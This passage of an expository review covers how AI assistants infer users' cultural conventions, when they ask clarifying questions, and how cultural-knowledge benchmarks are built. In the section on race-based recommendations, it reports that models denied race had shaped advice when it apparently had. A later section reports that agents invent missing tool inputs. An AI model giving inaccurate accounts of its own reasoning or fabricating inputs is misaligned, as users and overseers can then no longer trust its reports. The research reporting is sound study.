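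Writing in another language doesn't solve the problem. French is an official language in 29 countries, so a question in French about the tax year is still ambiguous. Miao and colleagues also translated their price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B then identified the country easily, but given only the final question, it still gave 29 per cent of prices in dollars. Given both cues, it gave 5 per cent in dollars.

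Naming the place helps most, but models still make mistakes. When Mor-Lan and colleagues put "Locale: Mexico" before a question, the more accurate models' remaining mistakes were more likely to be American answers.

### "Evening" and "few"

CAPRI includes questions that people in different countries answer differently, such as what hour the evening starts and how many things make "a few". These questions have no correct answer, so CAPRI measured how often a model's answer changed when the user came from a different country. Answers varied more when the model was given more cues, and when it was told to infer the user's background first.

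But a model's answers can vary with cultural cues without reflecting cultural knowledge. The researchers examined Gemini's words for ten clocks showing times from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. When the first cue appeared, the model switched from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. Because the change was nearly uniform, the model wasn't applying a Brazilian or a Korean idea of evening. The one-cue conversations are also shorter than the neutral ones, which may account for part of the change.

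Miao and colleagues report that Qwen's default answers were closest to those it gave Chinese users, as one might expect of a model from a Chinese company. The evidence is thin, since adding "I am from China" changed Qwen's answers in only two of 132 conversations (1.5 per cent), and adding the American equivalent changed them in five (3.8 per cent). The researchers describe these results as trends rather than rankings.

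CAPRI mostly tests how a system adapts its answers, and only partly how well it understands users. "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" means the same thing in Chicago and Lyon, and only the most useful reply differs. Even the clock questions require the model to choose a word, not to work out when a user who says "call me this evening" expects the call. Naming the country bears most directly on understanding, because a system needs the same evidence to interpret "2,000 a month" or "03/04". A model that notices a user's background but ignores it when answering may also ignore it when interpreting a request, but that would need a separate test.

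### Codenames and the value of knowing who is listening

Two studies of the word game Codenames Duet come closer to interpretation, because each turn depends on how a partner understands a single word. One player secretly chooses one or more targets from the 25 words on the table and gives a one-word clue, and the partner guesses the targets. In one example, a player gives "slip" as a clue for "fall" and "drop". Her partner thinks of a slip of paper and picks "receipt" and "check".

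For *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) recorded 794 games by 153 players, who also filled in questionnaires about themselves. They trained two small language models to predict players' guesses, with and without information about the players. The better model scored 65.0 out of 100 without this information and 67.3 when it had each player's age, country and whether English was their native language. Answers about moral and political views slightly lowered its score, to 64.6.

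In another task, the models predicted whether the partner would pick the word that the clue giver intended. They were measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of real cases the model finds. Without background information, all three models scored 0.57. Adding age, country and native language together lowered the scores to between 0.52 and 0.55, while personality test results raised the best score to 0.67. An assistant rarely has its user's personality test results and is more likely to know her age, country and native language.

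In *Communicate to Play*, White, Pandey and Pan (2024) used the same games to compare groups. They trained one program on guesses from a group and another on guesses from players outside it, then tested both on other people from the group. If a group has its own way of interpreting clues, the first program should do better.

| Whose guesses the program predicted | Trained on the same group | Trained on other players |
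|---|---|---|
| People with a graduate degree | 59.9% | 50.7% |
| People with a high-school or associate degree | 58.0% | 51.1% |
| Americans | 61.5% | 56.1% |
| People from other countries | 59.2% | 55.4% |
| Non-native speakers of English | 56.9% | 56.3% |
| People over 30 | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Women | 56.3% | 56.8% |

Education mattered more than country, and age made no useful difference. The test used only about a tenth of the games, so gaps of a point or two mean little. "People from other countries" is also not really a culture, and the program may have done better on that group only because the group differed from the Americans.

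White and colleagues then built a clue giver that works out what its partner is like during play. It carries a model of how each of several groups guesses. After every guess, it updates a score for each group:

new score = β × old score + (1 − β) × P(guess | clue, group)

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier guesses count. The clue giver then chooses its next clue for the group with the highest score. If a partner keeps making guesses that are likely under the "graduate" model, the clue giver gives clues that suit that model.

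This clue giver won more games than versions that assumed one fixed group. Its partners were all simulated, so the study doesn't show that the method works with people. But the method helped even when none of its models fit the partner, which is useful for designing an assistant. In one set of games, the partner simulated someone with a high-school education, and the clue giver had models only of people with bachelor's and graduate degrees. Switching between those two models still worked better than sticking to either.

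So the clue giver only had to find the model that best predicted its partner's guesses, not identify her group correctly. An assistant could do the same with words. White and colleagues' example is "boot", which means part of a car in Britain and a kind of shoe in America. If a user writes that her suitcase won't fit in the boot, the assistant can expect "bonnet" to mean part of a car too, without recording that she is British.

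### When the guess changes the advice

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested how chatbots respond to clues about a user's race. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some of the imaginary users stated their race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only mentioned something that models associate with a racial group, such as volunteering for a particular organisation, or wrote in a dialect, and the rest gave no clue.

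For each reply, the researchers looked up the share of people in the recommended places who belonged to the user's group. Stating a race raised that share a great deal for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. The indirect mentions raised it less, but consistently. Dialect had little effect on which places the models recommended, but it changed how they described them. They called neighbourhoods "chef-friendly" when replying to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" when replying to Asian users.

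A student who mentions a charity while asking about universities hasn't asked for a list based on her race. The model may also guess her race wrong, since anyone can volunteer for that charity. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to minority groups outside certain areas of American cities. A chatbot that steers Black users towards Black neighbourhoods without being asked could help keep those divisions in place.

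Users also had no reliable way to find out whether race had affected their recommendations. When the researchers asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?", the models often answered no. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that averaged 12.5 per cent Black residents when the request contained no clue to the user's race. When the request suggested that the user was Black, the average was 17.1 per cent if the model later denied that race had played a part and 36.5 per cent if it acknowledged that it had. A model's account of its own answer may not match what produced it, so the denial needn't be a deliberate lie.

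Even users who wanted the model to consider their race could get a poor result. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The prompts were artificial, the models date from 2024, and the only backgrounds the study covers are four American racial groups. Still, it shows that a model can use a cue too much as well as too little. Models in CAPRI overlooked evidence that should have changed a unit, while models in this study used similar evidence to change advice about where to live. Training a model only to pay more attention to cultural cues may fix the first problem but worsen the second.

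### People who don't match a country

CAPRI treats each country as a culture, as most research of this kind does. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that region, language and religion would divide people more finely. The UK was an awkward case because people there measure temperature in Celsius and driving speed in miles per hour, and use both metric and imperial units for distances and room sizes. The researchers dropped British distances and room sizes from the test because there was no single right answer.

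People don't always use official units, either. Some of the people who played the chatbot gave room sizes in *jō* for Japan or *pyeong* for South Korea, while the models used only the standard units.

Bicultural users are harder to fit into the formula because B stands for one background at a time. If the system assigns a probability of 0.5 each to France and the United States, it is unsure which applies. But a woman who grew up in both countries may think of the weather in Celsius and her oven in Fahrenheit. More evidence that she is French, or that she is American, won't show which scale she wants for a recipe.

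Migration causes a related problem because a person's cues can point to different countries. A man named Antoine with a Chicago postcode may be a new immigrant or an immigrant's grandson. His name is evidence of his family's background, while his postcode is evidence of where he shops and so which units his thermometer probably uses. Both cues in a CAPRI conversation always come from the same country, so the dataset can't show how a model would weigh them against each other.

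Most of the people who checked the cues had qualified through years spent in one of the ten countries but now lived in the US or the UK. Some answered in the units of the country where they currently lived, and the researchers discarded their data. This was reasonable, because the task was to answer for somebody else and these people seemed to have ignored the cues. Still, someone from Brazil who has lived in Boston for years may no longer want Brazilian units.

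One way to avoid these difficulties is to let B stand for a convention instead of a country. The system would then estimate separately whether the user wants Celsius, whether she writes the day before the month, and which currency she means, using her country and her earlier messages as evidence for each. If she writes "it was 75 degrees and lovely", that is stronger evidence of which temperature scale she uses than her nationality would be.

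### How far to go

Kantharuban and colleagues argue against ignoring a user's background, because an answer that does so isn't neutral. In their tests, recommendations for White users hardly changed when the request revealed their race. The default answer already suited them, while other users had to say more about themselves to get advice that fitted equally well. Similarly, an assistant that ignores signs of where its users live will give people in Seoul prices in dollars instead of won.

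An assistant should infer less from a user's background when people who share it differ more, and when the user is less able to spot a mistake. It can assume that a French user wants temperatures in Celsius, because nearly everyone in France uses it and the user would notice Fahrenheit at once. It has much less basis for inferring the user's religion, politics or taste in neighbourhoods, because people in France differ widely in these. If it leaves a university off a student's list because of her background, she can't notice the omission unless someone mentions that university.

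A reasonable rule is to infer units, currencies and formats readily, but to take values and tastes only from what the user says. If a student asks for universities with a large Black community, the assistant should use that preference. If she only mentions a charity, it should give her the same list it would give anyone with her grades and budget, preferably a broad one that includes historically Black colleges. Some users will have to type more, but they can decide what is relevant.

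Conventions about politeness fall somewhere between the two. If a user is Iranian, an assistant has good reason to consider that a driver's "be my guest" may be taarof, but not to assume that she wants to observe it herself. When helping her plan, it can keep both readings open until she says more.

A wrong emergency number can be dangerous. An assistant that has only guessed where the user is should name the place in its answer, as in "In Spain, call 112", so that a user in Mexico knows to look for another number.

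The same approach makes other guesses easy to correct. Writing "40 °C (104 °F)" serves users of either scale and adds only a few characters. An answer about rent can begin "Assuming you mean 2,000 rupees". For guesses that affect many answers, the product can show a setting the user can change, such as "Temperature: Celsius, guessed from your phone's region". The software itself should record what each guess was based on, because models' explanations of what influenced them are unreliable.

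An assistant with memory should store "gives prices in rupees" rather than "is Indian". The second note could lead the model to apply everything it associates with India to a later question about food or marriage. The assistant should apply corrections just as narrowly. If a user in London changes the speed in a driving plan from kilometres to miles per hour, the assistant should leave the weather forecast in Celsius.

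## Deciding when to ask the user

An assistant that begins an answer with "Assuming you mean 2,000 rupees" relies on the user to correct a wrong guess. It could instead ask which currency she means before answering. But a question takes her time even when the guess would have been right, so the assistant needs a way to decide whether asking is worthwhile.

### Comparing a question with a mistake

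The basic rule is to ask when the expected cost of a wrong reading is greater than the cost of the question:

P(wrong reading) × cost of a wrong reading > cost of asking

Suppose that answering a question about "03/04" takes the user 1 unit of effort, and that a reminder on the wrong day is as bad for her as 20 units of effort. An assistant whose only evidence is her British wording has a 1-in-13 chance of being wrong if it chooses 3 April. The expected loss from setting the reminder without asking is 20 ÷ 13, or 1.54 units, which is more than the 1 unit for a question, so it should ask. If it also knows that today is 10 March, the chance of error falls to 1 in 241 and the expected loss to 0.08 units, so it should set the reminder without asking.

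Lower stakes reverse the first result, so the assistant should act without asking. If the reminder is only to water the plants and the wrong day counts as a loss of 5, a 1 in 13 chance of error gives an expected loss of 0.38, less than the loss of 1 from asking. Dividing the loss from asking by the loss from a mistake gives the highest chance of error the assistant should accept without asking, which is 1 in 20 for the first reminder and 1 in 5 for the plants.

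These costs are invented, and no developer can measure the real ones exactly. But the rule depends only on their ratio, which a developer can estimate roughly for each kind of action, such as drafting a note, booking a table or paying a bill.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, trace the idea to value-of-information theory from the 1950s and 1960s. The theory compares the best decision available now with the best decision after hearing the answer. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) likewise recommends asking only when the answer would meaningfully change the decision. If a user asks whether the office is open on 03/04, and it is open on both March 4 and April 3, the assistant can say so without asking which date she means.

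The rule also depends on a realistic estimate of the risk, and models can be overconfident, as they were in the game of guessing numbers from clues. If an assistant puts the risk at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 13, it will calculate an expected cost of 0.2 for the first reminder and won't ask.

A single answer can be useful for many requests. It isn't worth asking about one date for watering plants, but if the user will write ten such dates and the assistant would misread them all in the same way, the expected loss rises to 3.8. That justifies one question, provided the assistant remembers the answer. "Do you write the day first?" is a better question than "Do you mean 3 April?" because the answer applies to all ten dates. It is also less intrusive than asking where the user comes from.

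### Alternatives to asking

An assistant can also act on its best guess and state it, as in "Reminder set for Friday 3 April". Suppose the burden on the user is 0.1 for reading the date, 2 for correcting a mistake and the full 20 for a mistake she misses, and that she notices 80 per cent of mistakes.

| What the assistant does | 1-in-2 chance of error | 1-in-13 chance of error | 1-in-241 chance of error |
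|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without stating the date | 10.00 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| Acts and states the date | 2.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Asks first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Stating the date is the best choice when the chance of error is 1 in 13, though the basic rule recommended asking. With these figures, asking is better only when the chance of error is above about 16 per cent. This depends heavily on whether she reads the confirmation. If she never does, stating the date is as risky as guessing silently.

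Offering both readings, as in "40 °C (104 °F)", works well when the assistant is only giving information. Setting reminders for both possible dates guarantees that one will be right, but the other interrupts the user needlessly, which is probably about as disruptive as asking a question. Setting both may still be the best choice if the user has put their phone away and can't answer.

A mistake does less harm if the assistant's action is reversible. The assistant can draft a message without sending it, or make a restaurant reservation that the user can cancel for free. It can also start with the steps that are the same under every reading of the request, such as looking up the restaurant's opening hours, and wait to ask until the readings lead to different actions. However, the user can undo an action only if she finds out about it in time.

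### Early chat models rarely checked

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with human experts in 300 conversations where the expert taught, supported or tried to persuade someone. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the experts' to contain one. In the emotional-support conversations, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification, while people did so in about 3 per cent of their messages.

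Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised the share of follow-up questions in its emotional-support messages from 11 to 42 per cent, well above the human 28 per cent, but its choice of when to ask still agreed poorly with people's. The models tested are now long out of date.

### What happens in real chats

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied records of real use: about 55,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Bing Chat, a commercial service that also ran on OpenAI models. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant.

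One taxonomy sorts grounding acts into three groups. Advancing acts show that the conversation is going well, addressing acts respond to a failure, and ambiguous acts try to prevent one.

| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn | The user asks for a story and the assistant begins one |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | "I understand" |
| Advancing | Follow-up | "Should it have a happy ending?" |
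| Ambiguous | Clarification | "Do you want a story, or a plan for one?" |
| Ambiguous | Over-response | The assistant adds a plan that the user didn't ask for |
| Addressing | Repair | "Just the story, please" |
| Addressing | Reformulation | The user puts the same request another way |
| Addressing | Restart | The user opens a new chat within 30 minutes and tries again |

GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. Its F1 score was 0.75 on 108 messages that the researchers had also labelled, so the percentages are approximate.

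The study's best-known result, that models asked for clarification a third as often as people, compares models with their own users. Users asked in 6 per cent of their messages and models in 2 per cent. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2 per cent of theirs. The tasks in the datasets differ, so a person answering the WildChat requests might have asked more often, but these figures don't show that.

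The gap in follow-up questions is more convincing. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. Models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their messages, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. A long reply can cover several interpretations without a question, but the user then has to find the part she wanted.

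Users of the AI systems often had to fix problems themselves. These repairs made up 18 per cent of their messages, compared with 3 per cent when the assistant was human. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7 per cent of sessions were retries of something that had gone wrong in the previous half hour.

Failures also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a failure was 12 per cent at first, but 30 per cent if the previous message had addressed one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. Conversations that began well were more likely to continue well. This doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, because a difficult request could cause both.

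### Predicting trouble before it happens

Shaikh and colleagues then tried to predict, from a user's message alone, what the user would do after the assistant replied. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat conversations labeled with the user's next act. It scored 0.61 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.51. A score of 0.61 is weak, even allowing for the unavoidable uncertainty of predicting before the assistant has replied.

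RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 real opening messages, built from the forecaster's most confident correct predictions. If the user would probably have to correct the model or clarify the request, as with "I need to remove a heart", the model should ask for clarification. If the user would be likely to build on the answer, as with a powerlifter who is unprepared a week before a competition, the model should add a follow-up question. For clear requests, such as converting one data type to another in a program, it should do neither.

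The models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23 per cent accuracy, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed, and about 2 per cent of the time when one was.

When the forecaster decided whether to add an instruction to ask a clarifying or follow-up question, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 24 to 54 per cent. The comparison favours this method because similar forecasters chose the test messages. RIFTS also doesn't check whether the question was good or whether its answer improved the result. One of its ambiguous messages is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a reply that listed the common causes and stated its assumptions would get no credit.

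### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often give the details of a request over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into single facts. One simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model could ask for these facts or wait for them.

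The 15 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored an average of 39 per cent lower than when they received the full instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance when the separate facts came as a list in one message. Their scores in the better conversations fell by only 16 per cent, but they became less consistent, with the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubling to about 50 points.

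Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to fill in missing details and propose a full answer too early, then rely on that answer even after new facts contradicted it. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Repeating what the user has said helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 per cent when it received the full instruction at once and 59 per cent when the instruction was split across separate messages. It reached 65 per cent when each message repeated all the earlier facts, and 77 per cent when a final message restated everything, though an assistant has no way to predict which message will be the last. Most of the inconsistency remained when the models were set to choose their words as predictably as possible.

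The study used simulated users, who revealed one fact at a time more strictly than most people would. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also had trouble when an instruction came in just two parts. So for the ask-or-act rule, the harm from a wrong reading includes its effect on any later replies that build on it.

### When the answer doesn't help

People can also stop asking. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle in which a helper sees a pattern of four blocks and tells a worker how to build it from 24 pieces, many of which look alike. Half the participants played the helper and half played the worker. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

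Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper had the pictures. Without them, clarifying questions and corrections became rarer, although earlier research on human pairs predicts more of both, because words are then the only way to catch a mistake. When one person asked GPT-4.1, "is that right?", it answered that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next piece. GPT-4.1 also failed to carry corrections forward. One participant told it to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle.

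Poelitz and colleagues think that such failures may explain why the pairs made less effort to check. The study had no human pairs of its own, and other models may behave differently. Still, it points to an unstated assumption behind the ask-or-act rule, that the asker will use the answer.

### Agents that ask late or never

Newer models differ widely in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues at the consultancy PwC gave three models 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks that were missing a piece of information, and let them question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but 52 per cent may not be too many, since every task was missing something, though an agent could complete some of them anyway.

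When the models did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50 per cent of the way through. To test whether that was too late, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points in a separate experiment. The table shows the share of short tool-using tasks that the agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
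|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of work already committed)

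If 60 per cent of an agent's steps so far depend on its guess about the goal, the user's answer can be worth at most 40 per cent of what it was worth at the start. In one example, an agent spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at step two would have saved the work. Asking about missing inputs is less urgent because an agent can sometimes work them out as it explores. The percentages come from small sets of tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

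A model that doesn't ask may still be able to recognise the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguity, often in 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions. But given the questions themselves, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so at most about 5 per cent of the time.

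The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it looks. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to answer yes, and the main task was to give an answer. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. But giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask, so assistants that search before they answer may have the same problem. For example, a page with the American start date of *MasterChef Junior* makes a question about the programme easy to answer, even though the user may be in Britain.

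An agent that lacks a detail it needs for an action may also make one up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a benchmark, *Noisy-ToolBench*, in which agents tended to do this instead of asking.

### Why training can discourage questions

In ordinary preference training, a rater or another model compares single replies. If a user writes "Remind me on 03/04", one reply might be "Done, I've set it for 4 March", and another "Do you mean 3 April or 4 March?" The first looks complete, while the second helps only after the user answers, which happens after the comparison ends. A model trained on many such comparisons may learn to guess instead of asking.

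Shaikh and colleagues found some evidence of this in their 2023 study. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. Those preferences are synthetic, so they don't show that people dislike questions. But the researchers also found that Llama models trained on human preferences used fewer grounding acts after that training.

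The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, the method used to teach taarof. The longer they trained it, the less the timing of its grounding acts matched people's. The trained model asked for clarification in 0.9 per cent of messages, up slightly from 0.5 per cent before training, so the experiment is better evidence of poor timing than of a fall in the number of questions.

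### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed what the reward measures. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a user's message.
2. For each reply, another language model plays the user, who has a hidden goal, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
3. A scoring program rates the whole conversation. It adds points for achieving the goal and for engaging the user, and subtracts points for length.
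4. Training makes the replies that led to better conversations more likely.

A clarifying question can now earn a high score if it leads to a better result two turns later. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking her, the original model decides to convert everything to lower case and remove common words, and the final program is wrong. The trained model first asks about her preferences, then writes a program that passes every test.

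Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original model and with an untrained copy prompted to ask questions.

| | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the document the user wanted (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

On average, task scores were 18.5 per cent higher than with the prompted version, and an AI judge rated the conversations 46.3 per cent more interactive. These relative gains are large partly because the starting scores were low. The gain in interactivity is also less surprising because training rewarded it directly.

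The trained model also asked when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it sought clarification for 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent for the original model. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common ambiguous requests are. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous. At these rates, the trained model would ask about 37 more of the ambiguous requests and 163 more of the clear ones. If every question causes the user the same amount of trouble, each of the 37 useful ones would have to save more than five times that much to justify all 200. A question could save that much when the request is about a visa appointment, but not when it is about watering plants.

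*When to Ask, When to Answer* tries to control this more directly by training a small program, on top of an unchanged language model, to choose between asking and answering. In a game of identifying an object from a description, this method came closer to the right number of questions than two established training methods did.

### Whether questions annoy people

Wu and colleagues tested whether answering an assistant's questions cancels out some of the work it saves. They had 201 people each write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three versions of the model. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent. People finished 10.4 per cent sooner with it than with the original model, and 15.6 per cent sooner than with the version that had only been told to ask.

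That last comparison partly supports the objection, because the prompted version often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Someone using CollabLLM also complained about having to repeat information. But people complained about the original model too, and one said that it agreed with almost everything and that there was no discussion.

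The participants had only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and the study required at least eight turns of conversation. Both conditions suit a model that asks questions, so the results are weak evidence about users who want a quick reminder. *Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) still lists the drawbacks of grounding, and its effects on task success and user satisfaction, as topics for future research.

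Guessing also shifts work to users. The people in WildChat and Bing Chat who repaired or restarted their requests had to notice the mistake and then explain what they had meant. A fair comparison weighs the time spent answering questions against the time spent correcting mistakes, including those found only after the appointment has passed.

Shaikh and colleagues warn in both of their studies that questions may also lead people to disclose sensitive information. An assistant that only needs to know the day for an appointment reminder has no reason to ask what the appointment is about.

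A well-worded question is easier to answer. If the assistant asks "Could you clarify the date?", the user has to work out what was unclear, but she can answer "3 April or 4 March?" with one word. If the assistant has several doubts about a booking, it can ask about the one most likely to cause a serious problem and state its assumptions about the rest.

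## Testing whether a system understands in context

An assistant may ask "3 April or 4 March?" because it noticed that the date was ambiguous, or because it asks about every date. Anyone who has to judge the assistant needs more than one kind of test to tell the difference. The polite Hindi refusal "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try") could be used in four:

| What the tester checks | Example | What a pass doesn't show |
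|---|---|---|
| Recall of a cultural fact | "How do Hindi speakers politely turn down an invitation?" | Whether the system recognises a refusal in a message |
| Recognition of an implied meaning | A friend answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi". Will she come? | Whether the system looks for an implied meaning when nobody asks about one |
| Use of context in an open reply | A user pastes in six replies and asks how many chairs she needs | Whether the system can handle corrections and later news |
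| Success in a whole conversation | She plans the dinner over 15 messages, and one guest changes his mind | Whether it would do as well with other users and tasks |

Models often pass one of these tests and fail the next. For example, they could define taarof but didn't practise it in role-play. Asking whether the friend will come draws attention to her remark in a way that asking about chairs doesn't. A system that counts the chairs correctly when all the facts are in one message may still go wrong when they are spread over several messages, as the models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* did.

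An assistant can also fail a simpler test and pass a harder one. For example, an assistant that has never seen the Hindi phrase can ask "So is she coming?" and still get the number of chairs right. A buyer who wants help with dinners should therefore test the assistant on that task, and use the simpler tests to find the cause of any failures.

### Recalling cultural facts

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on everyday knowledge that people seldom write down, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions supplied 500 questions. Five people from each place, nearly all of whom had lived there for more than half their lives, then answered every question in their own words. A model's answer counted as right if it matched any of theirs.

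The 16 models averaged 79 per cent on questions about the United States, 69 per cent on Spain, 51 per cent on Iran, 21 per cent on northern Nigeria and 12 per cent on Ethiopia, each in the local language. Part of this gap comes from language, since models did better on the Ethiopian questions in English than in Amharic. But language doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, where people speak the same language. Human reviewers judged 48 per cent of a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. GPT-4 also often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish.

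In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of a language and a place. They focused on results for the new pairs because developers may have trained models on the 2024 questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 60 per cent, level with the top-ranked system in the competition. It scored 85 per cent on Singapore in English and 31 per cent on Morocco in Arabic. In Tamil, it scored 65 per cent on Singapore and 39 per cent on Sri Lanka, so a developer can't assume that a model that scores well on one country will score well on others that use the same language.

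*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on customs that people described from their own experience, such as reserving a seat in Singapore with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned each custom into a question with four options, and five other people from the same place checked it. On the harder of two versions, models averaged 58 per cent on questions about North America and 38 per cent on those about the Middle East. Chinese models had no advantage on East Asia, where DeepSeek V3 scored 61 per cent and GPT-4o 65. In BLEnD, by contrast, Alibaba's Qwen did best on China. CulturalBench is entirely in English, which may explain the difference.

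*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), another test, relies less on local memory. Forty people used Wikipedia, travel and culture websites and a newspaper to write its 21,853 multiple-choice questions about India's states and territories. About three-quarters of the writers were native speakers of an Indian language. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 87 per cent overall. Models did worse on questions about north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura than on those about Delhi or Maharashtra.

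*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of public facts hardly separate models, because all the models train on the same web. That is a good reason not to choose between two assistants by their SANSKRITI scores. But if a model does badly on questions about Sikkim even though the facts come from public websites, a company with customers there should take the result seriously.

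Reversing a question can also reveal a gap in understanding. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) asks what people in a region use or eat, and also names the item and asks which region it belongs to. The reversed questions widened the performance gap between well-represented and poorly represented regions, possibly because models name a well-represented region when they are uncertain.

Newer models still have uneven knowledge. In *PUMA* (2026), a test about Poland that uses images and documents, Claude Fable 5 scored 85 out of 100 on geography and environment, 76 on history and culture, and 62 on contemporary life. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests whether models can apply what they know about food. GPT-5 did best, scoring 57 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. When it named the wrong cuisine, it was no more likely than chance to choose a related one.

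The published BLEnD, CulturalBench and SANSKRITI results all come from models that newer ones have replaced, and the two newer tests cover different material, so these scores don't show how the best systems of late 2026 rank.

### Whose answer counts

Every such test has a reference group, the people whose judgements it treats as correct. People within BLEnD's reference groups often disagreed with each other. On average, 3.16 out of five people, or 63 per cent, gave the most popular answer to a question. Myung and colleagues accept any of the five people's answers, which allows for variety but also lets a model pass with an answer that only one person gave.

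Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five checkers agreed on an answer. This reduced more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. Local people will score well on questions chosen because local people agree on them, so the human score of 92.4 per cent is weak evidence of how often they agree in general.

Agreement among five people is also weak evidence about a country. Suppose that 60 per cent of local people would choose a certain answer. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen checkers choose it is

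5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.34

So a custom that two in five people don't follow has about a one-in-three chance of being treated as settled in the test. With 20 checkers and the same 80 per cent requirement, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

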